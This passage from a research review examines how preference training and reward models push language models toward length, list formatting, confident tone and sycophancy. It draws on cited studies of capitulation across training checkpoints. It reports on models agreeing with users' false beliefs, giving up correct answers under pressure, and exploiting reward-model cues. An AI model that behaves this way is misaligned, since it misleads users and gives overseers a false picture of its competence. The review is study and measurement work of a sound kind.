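where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four sources once each has a diversity of 2 bits and a count of 4. If it cites each of them three times, the diversity is still 2 bits, but the count rises to 12. With diversity fixed, then, a higher count mostly means citing the same sources again. The experts may have disliked this repetition while still welcoming each new source. Search Arena's coefficient compares answers by how many sources they cite, so it could be positive for the same raters.

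ResearchQA showed the same pattern with larger effects, +11.7 points for diversity and −6.5 for count. Its annotators also penalised answers by 10.1 points when their citations did not match their reference lists. These experts had access to the cited sources and apparently noticed at least some of the faults.

Hou and colleagues then gave the same pairs to four language models acting as judges, which could not open the sources. On SciArena, all four rewarded diverse citations more than the experts did. A one-standard-deviation lead in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 5 to 7.5 points with the models and 1.8 points with the experts. Skywork-Critic-70B, the only one trained specifically to judge, penalised a higher number of citations by 12.8 points. Llama penalised it slightly, and the other two showed no clear preference. On ResearchQA, none penalised mismatched citations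 as strongly as the experts did.

Hou and colleagues also damaged the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair, leaving the answer's text unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles, or replacing the publication years with wrong ones, made all four judges less likely to prefer that answer, by 6 to 20 points. Wrong years in the past lowered preference for an answer more than years in the future did. A judge that was checking whether the references were real should have found future dates at least as suspicious, because a paper from the future cannot exist. The judges react to how references look, but it is uncertain how far they assess validity.

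What a reward model learns about citations therefore depends on who supplied the preferences. A rater comparing the two replies about the piano could look up Margaret Hollis and find that she does not exist. Specialists with the sources in front of them might well check, but if users of a public site do not, they will teach a reward model that naming her improved the reply.

### Cues that models favour more than people do

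Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to carrying out all four steps of the audit. They studied five response features: length, list formatting, technical jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and used double rewriting to make pairs of responses that differed mainly in that feature. Crowdworkers judged most of the pairs, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge.

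They gave the same pairs to four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. They also counted the features in 2,500 pairs from that collection. When only one of the two responses used a list, it was the chosen response 65.5% of the time.

| Feature | Share of training pairs in which the response with the feature won | People's preference for it on controlled pairs | Reward models' preference for it on controlled pairs |
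|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 65.5% | About 90% | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Length | Not applicable (a matter of degree) | 33.7% | 60.1% |

Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with the choices on the controlled pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, but the difference in sign is more important because, on average, people slightly disfavored these features and the reward model favored them.

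The averages hide three patterns. Lists fit the simple version of the preference explanation, in which raters like a feature, the chosen responses contain more of it, and the reward models learn to score it higher. The models favored lists about as strongly as people did.

People disliked jargon when the rest of the answer stayed the same, choosing the version with jargon only about a fifth of the time. In the training data, however, responses with jargon won slightly more than half of the comparisons in which only one response had it. This lean is small and could be due to chance unless at least 500 or so of the 2,500 pairs differed in this way. If it is real, it is probably because people who know a subject well use more technical terms and also give better answers. Unlike people, the reward models were close to neutral about jargon.

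A reward model can learn to favour a cue in this way even if no rater likes the cue. Suppose raters care only about completeness, and the longer answer is more complete in 70% of pairs (an invented figure). Longer answers then win 70% of the comparisons. A reward model that cannot detect completeness fits these comparisons best by scoring the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If a concise answer were compared with a padded copy that is no more complete, raters would be indifferent or annoyed by the padding, but the reward model would score the padded copy higher every time.

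This is the same problem as ecological validity, with raters' approval in place of correctness. Length predicts approval across the dataset as a whole, and the reward model also uses it in cases where it predicts nothing. The reliance would then come from preference training, as the preference explanation holds, but not from raters preferring longer answers. Telling raters to ignore length would not help, because they would already be ignoring it.

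Bharadwaj and colleagues' own length result does not quite fit this account either. People chose the longer version in about a third of the controlled pairs, and the reward models chose it in 60%. If the reward models had learned to prefer length from their training data, the chosen responses in that data should have tended to be longer. But the correlation between length and preference in the training sample was about the same as in people's choices on the controlled pairs, where they mostly preferred the shorter version.

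Noise may be part of the explanation, since with only 89 usable pairs, a 60% preference is barely distinguishable from an even split. The gap between the reward models and people is too large to be explained by noise, but it does not necessarily mean that the models mispredicted the original raters' preferences. The crowdworkers who judged the controlled pairs were not the people who labelled the training data, and having to justify each choice in writing may have made them less tolerant of padding.

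The possible combinations of results point to different sources:

| Chosen responses in the data | Raters on controlled pairs | Reward model on the same pairs | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More of the cue | Prefer it | Prefers it | Raters rewarded the cue |
| More of the cue | Indifferent, or dislike it | Prefers it, or tolerates it more than raters do | The cue accompanied something that raters wanted |
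| No more of the cue | Indifferent, or dislike it | Prefers it | The base model, a few influential pairs, or faults in the test pairs |
| More of the cue | Prefer it | Indifferent, or dislikes it | A later correction, or other training data |

This study's result for length belongs in the third row. The rewriting could explain it, since a longer version often contains extra details, which the reward models may have valued more than people did. The count could also have missed a few strongly biased pairs. The remaining possibility is that a reward model inherits from its base model a preference for length that no rater taught it.

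## How optimisation enlarges a small preference

Even if raters choose the longer of two equally good answers only 60% of the time, a model trained on their choices may end up writing the longer answer almost every time. How often it does so depends largely on a setting that limits how much training can change the model.

### From 60% to 98%

Developers rarely train a model to maximise reward alone. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out what would happen if they did. If 51% of raters preferred one of two answers, the model would give that answer every time, even if the reward model represented the raters perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

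average reward − κ · KL(new model ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the starting model's, and κ sets the size of the penalty. (κ is the inverse of the β used earlier. Many papers write β for the penalty itself.)

The effect on a long answer L and an equally good short answer S follows in three steps:

1. The raters' choices determine the reward gap. Under the usual formula for raters' choices, known as the Bradley–Terry model, a 60% preference for L implies r(L) − r(S) = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41.
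2. At the optimum, moving a little probability from S to L must bring no further gain, so the extra reward must equal the extra penalty. This gives r(L) − r(S) = κ × (the change in the log-odds of L over S).
3. The log-odds therefore change by (ln 1.5)/κ, which means that the odds of L over S are 1.5^(1/κ) times what they were.

With a penalty of 0.1, the odds of the long answer grow by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, so a model that began by writing long and short answers equally often now writes the long one 98% of the time. With a penalty of 1, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5, and the model writes the long answer 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it.

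| Penalty κ | Odds multiplied by | Long answers, starting from 50% | Long answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that developers typically choose penalties between 0.01 and 0.1, so 98% is at the mild end of what the formula predicts. But the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing the penalty by ten.

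Enlarging a majority is often useful. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer and the rest make careless mistakes, a developer wants the model to be right much more than 60% of the time. Slocum and colleagues compare this benefit to majority voting, which cancels out random errors. But the formula has the same effect when raters really disagree. If 60% of raters thought it fine to give away the grandmother's piano and 40% thought it wrong, a model trained with a penalty of 0.1 could go from an even split to saying "fine" 98% of the time, and its users would not learn that people disagree.

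Under this formula, length decides the outcome only when raters see little else to choose between, as with an answer and a padded copy of it. Suppose raters would choose a sound answer over an unsound one of the same length 80% of the time, a reward gap of ln 4. If the unsound answer is longer and the two preferences add, the sound answer's reward is still higher by ln 4 − ln 1.5, or about 0.98. With a penalty of 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of the sound answer by about 18,000.

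### Going beyond the training examples

A model with only two possible answers can at most always write the longer one, but a real model can write answers longer than most of those that raters saw. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train a model with 2.8 billion parameters on a public set of human preferences between assistant replies. The preferred replies averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. The trained model's replies were about twice as long as either. Smaller penalties produced longer replies, as the formula predicts if reward keeps rising with length.

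The preferred replies surely differed from the rejected ones in other ways too, and some of those differences may require more words. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, ran a more controlled test with bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 of them per response. After DPO on pairs in which the chosen response had three headings and the rejected one had two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. After training with the labels swapped, it wrote 1.1, and after training on pairs in which both responses had three headings, it wrote 6.1.

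Fine-tuning the same model on the three-heading responses alone lowered its heading count to 4.4. Supervised fine-tuning moved the model toward the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, far past both. A developer who checks only that the chosen responses are a reasonable length could therefore miss that DPO might make the model's responses much longer.

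### When agreement earns a higher reward

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend this reasoning from two answers to everything a model might write. They ask when training will make a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if a response agrees and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the rate of agreement = Cov₀(g, exp(r/κ)) / E₀[exp(r/κ)],

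where Cov₀ and E₀ are the covariance and the average over the starting model's own responses. Agreement becomes more common if, among those responses, it tends to go with high reward. When the penalty is large, the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing) / κ,

where p is the starting model's rate of agreement. With p = 50%, a gap of 0.41 and a penalty of 1, this gives a rise of 10 percentage points, the same as in the example about length.

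Because of the factor p(1 − p), the same reward can affect two models differently. Shapira and colleagues conclude that when a model is sure of the facts whatever the user says, optimisation has almost nothing to amplify. That protection weakens as the penalty shrinks. If all agreeing responses earned a reward 0.41 higher than the rest, an agreement rate of 1% would rise to only about 1.5% with a penalty of 1, but to 37% with a penalty of 0.1.

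Averages can also mislead when the penalty is small, because exp(r/κ) gives enormous weight to the few highest-scoring responses. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model agrees half the time and every agreeing response scores 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the tenth scores 2. The penalty then determines even the direction of the change. Agreement rises to 62% with a penalty of 1, but falls below 0.1% with a penalty of 0.1, because the model learns to write the high-scoring correction.

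Counts of raters' choices can mislead in a similar way. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, perhaps because it flatters the user absurdly. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall. But the reward depends on the average log-odds of winning, which is slightly negative, so agreeing responses get a lower reward on average than the correction. This means that weak optimisation may not strengthen a habit even if raters favour it in more than half of comparisons.

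The theory assumes unlimited preference data, a reward model that can fit any pattern of scores, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training meets none of these assumptions, and developers often stop it early. To test the predictions, Shapira and colleagues gave a model questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. They had it write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question, then scored them with public reward models. Agreeing responses earned a higher average reward than correcting ones on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several responses from another model increased agreement, and picking from more responses increased it further. On the remaining questions, the same procedure reduced agreement.

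The reward models thus favoured correction on most questions, and the measured gaps may not come from agreement itself. The researchers used different instructions to obtain the two kinds of response and did not control for length, assertiveness or hedging, so some of the apparent reward for agreement could be a reward for sounding sure.

### A trait that no rater rewarded

Preference training can also strengthen a habit without any rater, because many developers now build preference data from the outputs of two models. Geng and colleagues developed one such method, delta learning, in which every chosen response comes from a larger model and every rejected response comes from a smaller one. Nobody compares the responses, since the larger model's are usually better.

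*RLVF* (2024), a paper on learning from verbal feedback, derives the optimum for data of this kind. If C(y) and R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to a response y, then

new probability ∝ starting probability × [C(y)/R(y)]^(1/κ).

Any difference between the two teachers, wanted or not, therefore enters the reward. Suppose the larger model sounds certain in 55% of its responses and the smaller one in 45%, and they are otherwise alike. Among pairs with one certain and one hedged response, the certain one is the chosen one 60% of the time. This affects the trained model just as a 60% preference for certainty among raters would, although no rater was involved.

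Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that a model can pick up a habit in this way even when the data contain almost no examples of it. They measured capitulation in OLMo-3-7B on 1,000 exam questions that all their models answered correctly at first. After objections such as "Are you sure?", the model abandoned 12.5% of its correct answers before DPO and 31.6% after.

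About half of the DPO data came from delta learning, in which Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones. On the same test, Qwen3-32B capitulated 13.6% of the time and Qwen3-0.6B 0.6%. Training on this half alone raised OLMo's rate to at least 35%. Training on the other half, in which GPT-4.1 had picked the better response from a pool of models, raised it to only 21%. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected labels in the delta-learning data, the rate fell to 0.6%, though the swap made the model much worse at answering exam questions.

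The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which the data reward agreement directly, doesn't seem to explain the rise. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11. A model judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one just 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help, which suggests that the cause is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

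DPO does not always have this effect. The developers of Tülu 3 used data that GPT had judged, and their model's capitulation rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%.

It is less clear what the teachers transmitted. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the log of the ratio between their capitulation rates explained about three quarters of the variation in the trained models' rates. But capitulation often rose with size, so the student could be learning something else about larger models. Two of the pairs help to separate these explanations, and they disagree:

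| Chosen / rejected teacher | Teachers' capitulation rates | Trained model's rate (12.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B / OLMo-2-32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-14B / Qwen3-4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% |

In the first pair, the smaller model capitulated more, and training the student to prefer its responses made the student capitulate more, as Blank and colleagues' account predicts. In the second pair, the chosen teacher capitulated slightly less than the rejected one, yet the student's capitulation rate nearly doubled. Larger models may also follow instructions better, and several of the objections were instructions, such as "Correct yourself immediately". A student that had learned to follow instructions more closely would capitulate to these more often.

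The comparison between responses mattered more than the chosen responses. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that contrast good and bad responses raised it at least as much as DPO did.

### Length, confidence and authority

The evidence for amplification is strongest for the length of a model's own writing, where Park and colleagues observed roughly what the formula predicts. Length can be measured in every response, so a developer can also check for an unwanted difference between two teachers by comparing the average lengths of their responses.

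Every response also has a tone, so the same argument should apply to expressed confidence. Recent reward models strongly favour direct answers, so training should make models sound surer. *Reward Bias Substitution* offers some evidence against this. It trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent reward model with a penalty of only 0.02, and the confidence that the model stated in its answers did not change. Training may have stopped far from the optimum, or the training prompts may have given the model little reason to state its confidence. The experiment also did not measure assertive tone, which differs from stated confidence.

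Training's effect on how often a model cites authorities is easier to predict than its effect on how readily the model yields to them. A model that learns from a teacher that favours citations should cite more, and counting citations before training would reveal the difference. But few training prompts may contain an authority for the model to yield to. Blank and colleagues' objections included "An expert in this field says that answer is definitely wrong" and an appeal to a textbook. The main results average these with objections that cite nobody, and therefore do not show whether DPO made the model more responsive to experts or to objections of any kind.

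Before DPO, the model already abandoned 97.5% of its correct answers when an objection named a wrong answer. That left almost no room for the flip rate to rise, though the influence of these objections could still have grown.

None of these studies tested whether a model that learns to use a cue more in its writing also comes to trust that cue when it reads or judges. To test this, a researcher could have one model answer the same questions twice, once assertively and once with hedges, and discard any pair whose claims differ. The researcher could then train one student model to prefer the assertive answers and another to prefer the hedged ones, and compare how the two judge new pairs and respond to confident users. If the student models differed only in how they wrote, amplification during preference training could explain confident writing but not deference to confident people.

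## Comparing checkpoints from base model to release

Comparing a model's checkpoints can show whether it relied on a cue before preference training or only afterwards. Early comparisons gave conflicting results. According to Yao and colleagues, Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large models agreed with a user's stated opinions before any RLHF, and that RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. A 2023 rerun of one of their tests on OpenAI's base models found almost no such agreement. The two results came from different companies' models, so neither could show what a given stage of training does.

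It is more informative to follow a single lineage, meaning a base model and the models that developers trained from it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a lineage with a public checkpoint for each stage.
2. Give every checkpoint the same questions and cues, with the same wording and order of options.
3. Check that each checkpoint understands the task, since a model that cannot follow a conversation may seem to resist pressure in it.
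4. Compare the pushes, and compare flip rates only on questions where the checkpoints' own answers have similar leads.
5. Find the stage at which the reliance changes.

The fourth step matters because post-training makes models much firmer, and firmer models change their answers less often. In the lineages that Yao and colleagues tested, post-training made the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice 2 to 20 times as large, while accuracy mostly changed by only a few points.

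Comparing checkpoints shows when a change happened but cannot fully explain it. Each stage brings new data, more training, and often a new training objective, and any of these could have caused the change.

### Base models already rank their sources

Yao and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters from five lineages: OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama 3.1 base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions and 40 wordings that each name one of the answer options. The wordings differ in who makes the claim, how reliable that person is and how strongly they state it.

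To test whether post-training changes which wordings have the most influence, the study compared ten selected pairs of wordings in every lineage and on every set of questions. In 196 of the 200 cases, the same wording had more influence on both the base model and its released descendant.

Two of the ten comparisons concern expressed confidence. Both "I'm quite sure the answer is B" and "I insist the answer is B" move base models toward B more than "I think the answer might be B" does, so base models respond to a confident tone before any rater has rewarded it.

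Insisting has the opposite effect when the user reports someone else's view. Models move further toward answer B when told that a professor "said" it is correct than when told that the professor "insisted" it is, and the same is true for a stranger. Writers may tend to use "insisted" for claims that others doubt. Whatever the reason, a model is more likely to learn this distinction from ordinary text than from raters' choices between answers.

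Post-training reordered the middle of the ranking. The figure of 196 does not mean that the whole ranking stays fixed, because forty wordings can form 780 pairs. Only one of the ten comparisons tests reliability directly. It compares a professor with a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time", and none of the ten compares a professor with an ordinary stranger.

In base models, the strongest and weakest wordings differed by only one or two in log-odds. Post-training increased this difference several-fold in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in Llama 3.1 or Tülu 3. For deference, the first three lineages therefore fit the account in which pretraining creates a tendency and later stages strengthen it, while the other two fit the account in which it comes from pretraining alone.

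### How large the pushes should be

With four options, the benchmark push for a source that is right with probability q is ln[3q / (1 − q)], as given earlier. The table compares the pushes that Yao and colleagues measured with this benchmark, calculated for invented values of q. Each measured push is relative to a bare mention of the option, so it shows what the source added.

| Source | Assumed reliability | Justified push | Base models, beyond a bare mention | Released models, beyond a bare mention |
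|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor of the subject | 90% | +3.3 | About +1 | +2 to +4 in three lineages, about +1 in the others |
| Stranger who is almost always wrong | 5% | −1.8 | About 0 | Slightly negative |

By this measure, base models give too little weight to a professor. A push of 1 would be appropriate for a source that is right 48% of the time, while pushes of 2 to 4 would be appropriate for sources that are right 71% to 95% of the time. Where post-training increased the professor's weight, it may have brought the models closer to the weight a real specialist deserves.

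The models' clearest errors are in how they respond to the bare mention and the unreliable stranger. The bare mention should not move an answer at all, but it accounts for at least half of the professor's full push. The full push is therefore at least twice the credit in the table, which makes it at least 4 in the three lineages where the credit grew. A push of 4 is justified only if professors are right at least 95% of the time. The unreliable stranger should push a model away from the option he names, but no wording did so in any checkpoint.

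The user's influence is also hard to justify, because an unidentified user who insists on an answer influences these small models more than a professor of the subject does. In Qwen2.5 base models, the effect of the user's plain opinion was 0.5 larger than that of the professor's statement at 7 billion parameters, but 0.5 smaller at the largest size. This shift occurs before post-training, so larger models seem to learn from their pretraining text to give experts more weight.

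Post-training can also teach a model to use information about a source's reliability. When the prompt described a source as nearly always wrong, no base model of any size gave it noticeably less weight, but the released Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion parameters or more reduced the source's push by about 4.

Some of the growth in pushes may only reflect more extreme probabilities. If post-training multiplied every log-odds by 3, a lead of 2 would become 6 and a push of 1 would become 3. The same answers would still flip, because the cue's influence relative to the model's other evidence would not change. Such scaling cannot explain every difference between lineages, because Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 also became firmer without a wider range of pushes.

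*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) tested 56 models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters, on questions with two options. It compared 23 base models with their instruction-tuned releases on the same questions. Tuning raised the correct answer's lead over the wrong one by a median of 10.75 in log-odds and increased the push of a wrong suggestion by 2.67. As a result, the share of answers that flipped fell from 23.3% to 16.3%.

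Most of the increase in push came from the larger scale of the tuned models' log-odds, with leads spread over a range about four times as wide as in the base models. When De Marez and colleagues divided each push by this spread, they found no reliable difference between base and tuned models. Instruction tuning had made the models surer of the correct answer, but not clearly more or less responsive to cues.

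This protection depended on model size. Above 7 billion parameters, tuned models consistently flipped less than their base models under the cue that affected them most. Below that size, the results were mixed, and when tuning made a small model flip more, the increase was often large.

Confidence and authority both had large effects across the full set of models. Users who said they were very unsure flipped 17% of correct answers, while those who said they were very sure flipped 47%. An expert's endorsement flipped 55%, compared with 46% for a random person's. But users who said they were professors without favouring an answer flipped fewer than 1%.

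The figures in the last paragraph pool base and tuned models, so they do not show whether tuning changed the effect of confidence. On matched questions, tuning reduced the flip rate by 9.1 percentage points when users stated a belief and by 6.3 when the prompt cited an outside source or majority opinion. Only the first reduction held up when De Marez and colleagues allowed for variation between models.

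### Giving up a stated answer

Capitulation develops differently during training. Yao and colleagues let each model answer a question, then replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. They could test only three base models this way, because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, these base models abandoned at most 20% of their correct answers at almost every level of firmness, and almost none of their firmest. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. Because the comparison matches answers by firmness, the difference cannot be explained by the released models' answers being less firm. In every lineage with a measurable base model, post-training made the models more likely to abandon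 an answer.

Preference training increased capitulation in some models and reduced it in others. In Tülu 3, capitulation was highest after SFT, and DPO reduced it. In OLMo-2, it grew at every stage from SFT to release. Blank and colleagues also found that DPO reduced capitulation in Tülu 3 but increased it in OLMo-3. The effect seems to depend more on the data used at each stage than on DPO itself.

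Naming an alternative had a larger effect. When a user replied "I think the answer is B", post-trained models switched to B on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, they chose B on 12% to 52%. OLMo-2 gave up every one of its firmest correct answers after the reply. The reply might deserve slightly more weight than the earlier statement, since the user has seen the model's answer and still disagrees, but that cannot justify so large an effect. A model that was weighing evidence would give up firm answers less often than weakly held ones, as Qwen2.5's released model did.

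Llama 3.1's base model resisted bare objections, but when the user named an alternative, it changed its answer on about half the questions, however firm its original answer had been. The claim that capitulation begins in post-training is therefore strongest for bare objections.

### Yielding on moral questions

Huang and Cai seem to contradict even this narrower claim. They followed 30 lineages through 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, and found that both deference and capitulation were usually present before post-training. Between base model and release, the effect of an opposing opinion typically rose or fell by only 11 percentage points.

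Differences in method could explain the conflict. Huang and Cai planted the first verdict, which a model may abandon more readily than an answer it already favours. They also mainly used moral questions with two possible verdicts, which may matter because an objection to one implies the other. Yao and colleagues' base models did give in to bare objections on the one question set with two options.

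The training data may explain more. OLMo-3 7B abandoned its verdicts more often when given an opposing opinion. The increase was 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage and 59 points after 2,000 steps of midtraining, the stage in which the developers introduced data containing instructions. About 2,000 steps later, the model also gave in to bare objections more often. Its deference to opinions included with the question, before it had given a verdict, stayed about the same.

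That timing supports separating the two behaviours, because deference to a claim in the prompt did not need the new data, while capitulation in conversation increased when the data was added. In other lineages, similar data might not be added until SFT. Apertus v1 8B's capitulation, for instance, stayed low until that stage, although its pretraining text had included some instruction-style sources. K2-Horizon 3.7B fits this account less easily because it already capitulated at its first available checkpoint.

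Yielding before post-training also may not come from ordinary web text. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) lists the sources of OLMo-3's midtraining data, which include Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples, written out as text, and reasoning by finished models such as Google's Gemini. A base model trained on such text could learn habits that other models picked up in preference training. To test the pretraining explanation properly, researchers need checkpoints saved before the model trained on any of this data.

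### Which questions a model yields on

Two models can yield to an opposing opinion equally often but on different questions. Huang and Cai tested Meta's own Instruct model and Hermes 3, both built from the Llama 3.1 8B base. One of their moral accounts describes someone who puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. In this case, an opposing opinion raised Hermes 3's probability of abandoning its planted verdict from 12% to 94%, while the probability for Meta's model rose only from 49% to 60%.

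To find out when such differences arise, Huang and Cai tried to predict how strongly pressure would affect a released model on each of 240 questions. They first made predictions from an earlier checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added how much pressure had moved that checkpoint on each question. If E₀ is the squared error of the first predictions and E₁ that of the second, the share of the error removed is

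1 − E₁/E₀.

A value of 0 means that the earlier checkpoint's response to pressure was no help, and 1 means that it allowed perfect prediction.

For the effect of an opposing opinion on moral verdicts, base models removed at most 15% of the error, while the released model's own DPO checkpoint removed between 85% and 98%. Siblings, which are models trained from the same base in a different way, removed at most 44%. For Tülu 3 8B, its own DPO checkpoint removed 85% and the best sibling removed 19%.

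A DPO checkpoint is often very close to the released model, so it is not surprising that it predicts the released model well. The SFT results are more informative because a whole stage of preference training comes after them. In the OLMo-3 and Tülu 3 lineages, SFT checkpoints removed between 39% and 89% of the prediction error across a wider set of objections. Base models did much better at predicting five versions of OLMo-3 that had gone straight to reinforcement learning without SFT or DPO, removing between 33% and 94% of the error. This suggests that SFT and DPO change which questions a model yields on more than reinforcement learning alone does.

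An auditor who wants to know whether a released assistant would change its verdict on the grandmother's piano therefore cannot rely on its base model, and testing a sibling model would not help much either. Huang and Cai identified the fifth of questions on which pressure most affected Tülu 3 70B. Of the questions that the model's own DPO checkpoint placed in this group, 90% belonged there, compared with 50% of those that a sibling placed there.

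These results concern yielding in general. The main measures all use a "fairly confident" opinion, so they do not show when a confident tone began to have a larger effect than a hesitant one.

### What preference training adds after SFT

Yang and colleagues argue that preference training is blamed too much. They ran three tests on SmolLM3 3B, OLMo-3 7B and Tülu 3 8B at each publicly released training stage. The first, SycEval, measures how often a model abandons a correct answer after a rebuttal. The second, from Perez and colleagues, measures how often a model agrees with users' stated opinions, where 50% is neutral. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how often a model flatters users or avoids challenging them when giving advice.

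| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo-3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo-3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
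| | OLMo-3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained one. Preference training raised the score in only four, by 4.2 points on average. This is strong evidence that these models were already sycophantic before preference training.

The 92% figure sometimes understates the effect of preference training because it includes what the base model already did. Tülu 3's agreement with opinions rose by 12.7 points during SFT and by 7.2 during DPO, so DPO supplied over a third of the rise. The summary score for advice also omits a measure that DPO changed substantially. When users described a conflict in which most readers had judged the user at fault, DPO made OLMo-3 and Tülu 3 avoid direct guidance 16 to 18 points more often.

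The largest late increase came after SFT and preference training. OLMo-3's agreement with opinions rose by 11.7 points in the last stage, which Yang and colleagues describe as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Checking whether an answer is correct should not reward agreement with political or philosophical opinions, and they do not explain the rise.

The high scores of base models on rebuttals can be reconciled with Yao and colleagues' results. Every rebuttal here named an alternative answer, and Yao and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1's base model often gave way to rebuttals of this kind. The format may also have raised the scores, since base models had to continue a transcript after the words "Revised Answer:", which suggest a revision is due.

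SFT sharply reduced capitulation on school mathematics in all three lineages, but raised it on medical questions. In Tülu 3, capitulation fell from 55% to 28% on mathematics and rose from 61% to 80% on medicine. Preference training then lowered capitulation on medical questions in all three lineages. Fine-tuned models may keep their answers more often in mathematics because they can check a sum more easily than a medical claim.

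These rates do not come from matched questions. Yang and colleagues counted only rebuttals to correct first answers, and different checkpoints get different questions right. They also did not match the answers by how strongly the model favored them over the alternatives. A change in the rate from one stage to the next may therefore reflect differences in which questions were counted or in how strongly the models favored their answers, as well as a change in how the models respond to users.

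Two of the four kinds of rebuttal appeal to authority. The user either claims to be an expert in the field or cites an invented paper and quotes its abstract. Separate rates for these two kinds could show when each model began to defer to credentials and citations, but the published rates for each stage combine all four.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, then measured how strongly training examples activated it. The datasets that activated it most strongly all came from SFT, and the models trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples in SFT as in preference training.

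This direction probably doesn't measure only sycophancy. One of the highest-scoring datasets for Tülu 3 consists of school mathematics problems, including one about a Mr. Johnson taking his children to a swimming pool. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words. The volume comparison also doesn't account for what preference training does with its examples. In all three lineages, chosen responses activated the direction more than rejected ones did, and DPO can amplify such a difference even when it is small.

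Raters' preferences may still be partly responsible for a bias that originates in SFT, because models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

### The missing test of length

None of these four studies isolates the effect of an argument's length. Yao and colleagues' 40 wordings are all short, and they don't vary length while keeping the claim the same. Yang and colleagues' longer rebuttals add a justification or an abstract, so a model might yield to the extra content rather than to the length.

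The evidence on length comes from reward models and judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini's study of story judges comes closest to comparing training stages, but it tested which text a model prefers, not whether a longer argument is more likely to change the model's answer.

Researchers could easily extend Yao and colleagues' method to test the effect of length. They could give every checkpoint the statement "I think the answer is B" both alone and followed by several sentences that restate the user's view without adding a reason or repeating the letter B, then find the first stage at which the longer version influences the model's answer more than the shorter one.

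## Ruling out prompt format and finding the mechanism

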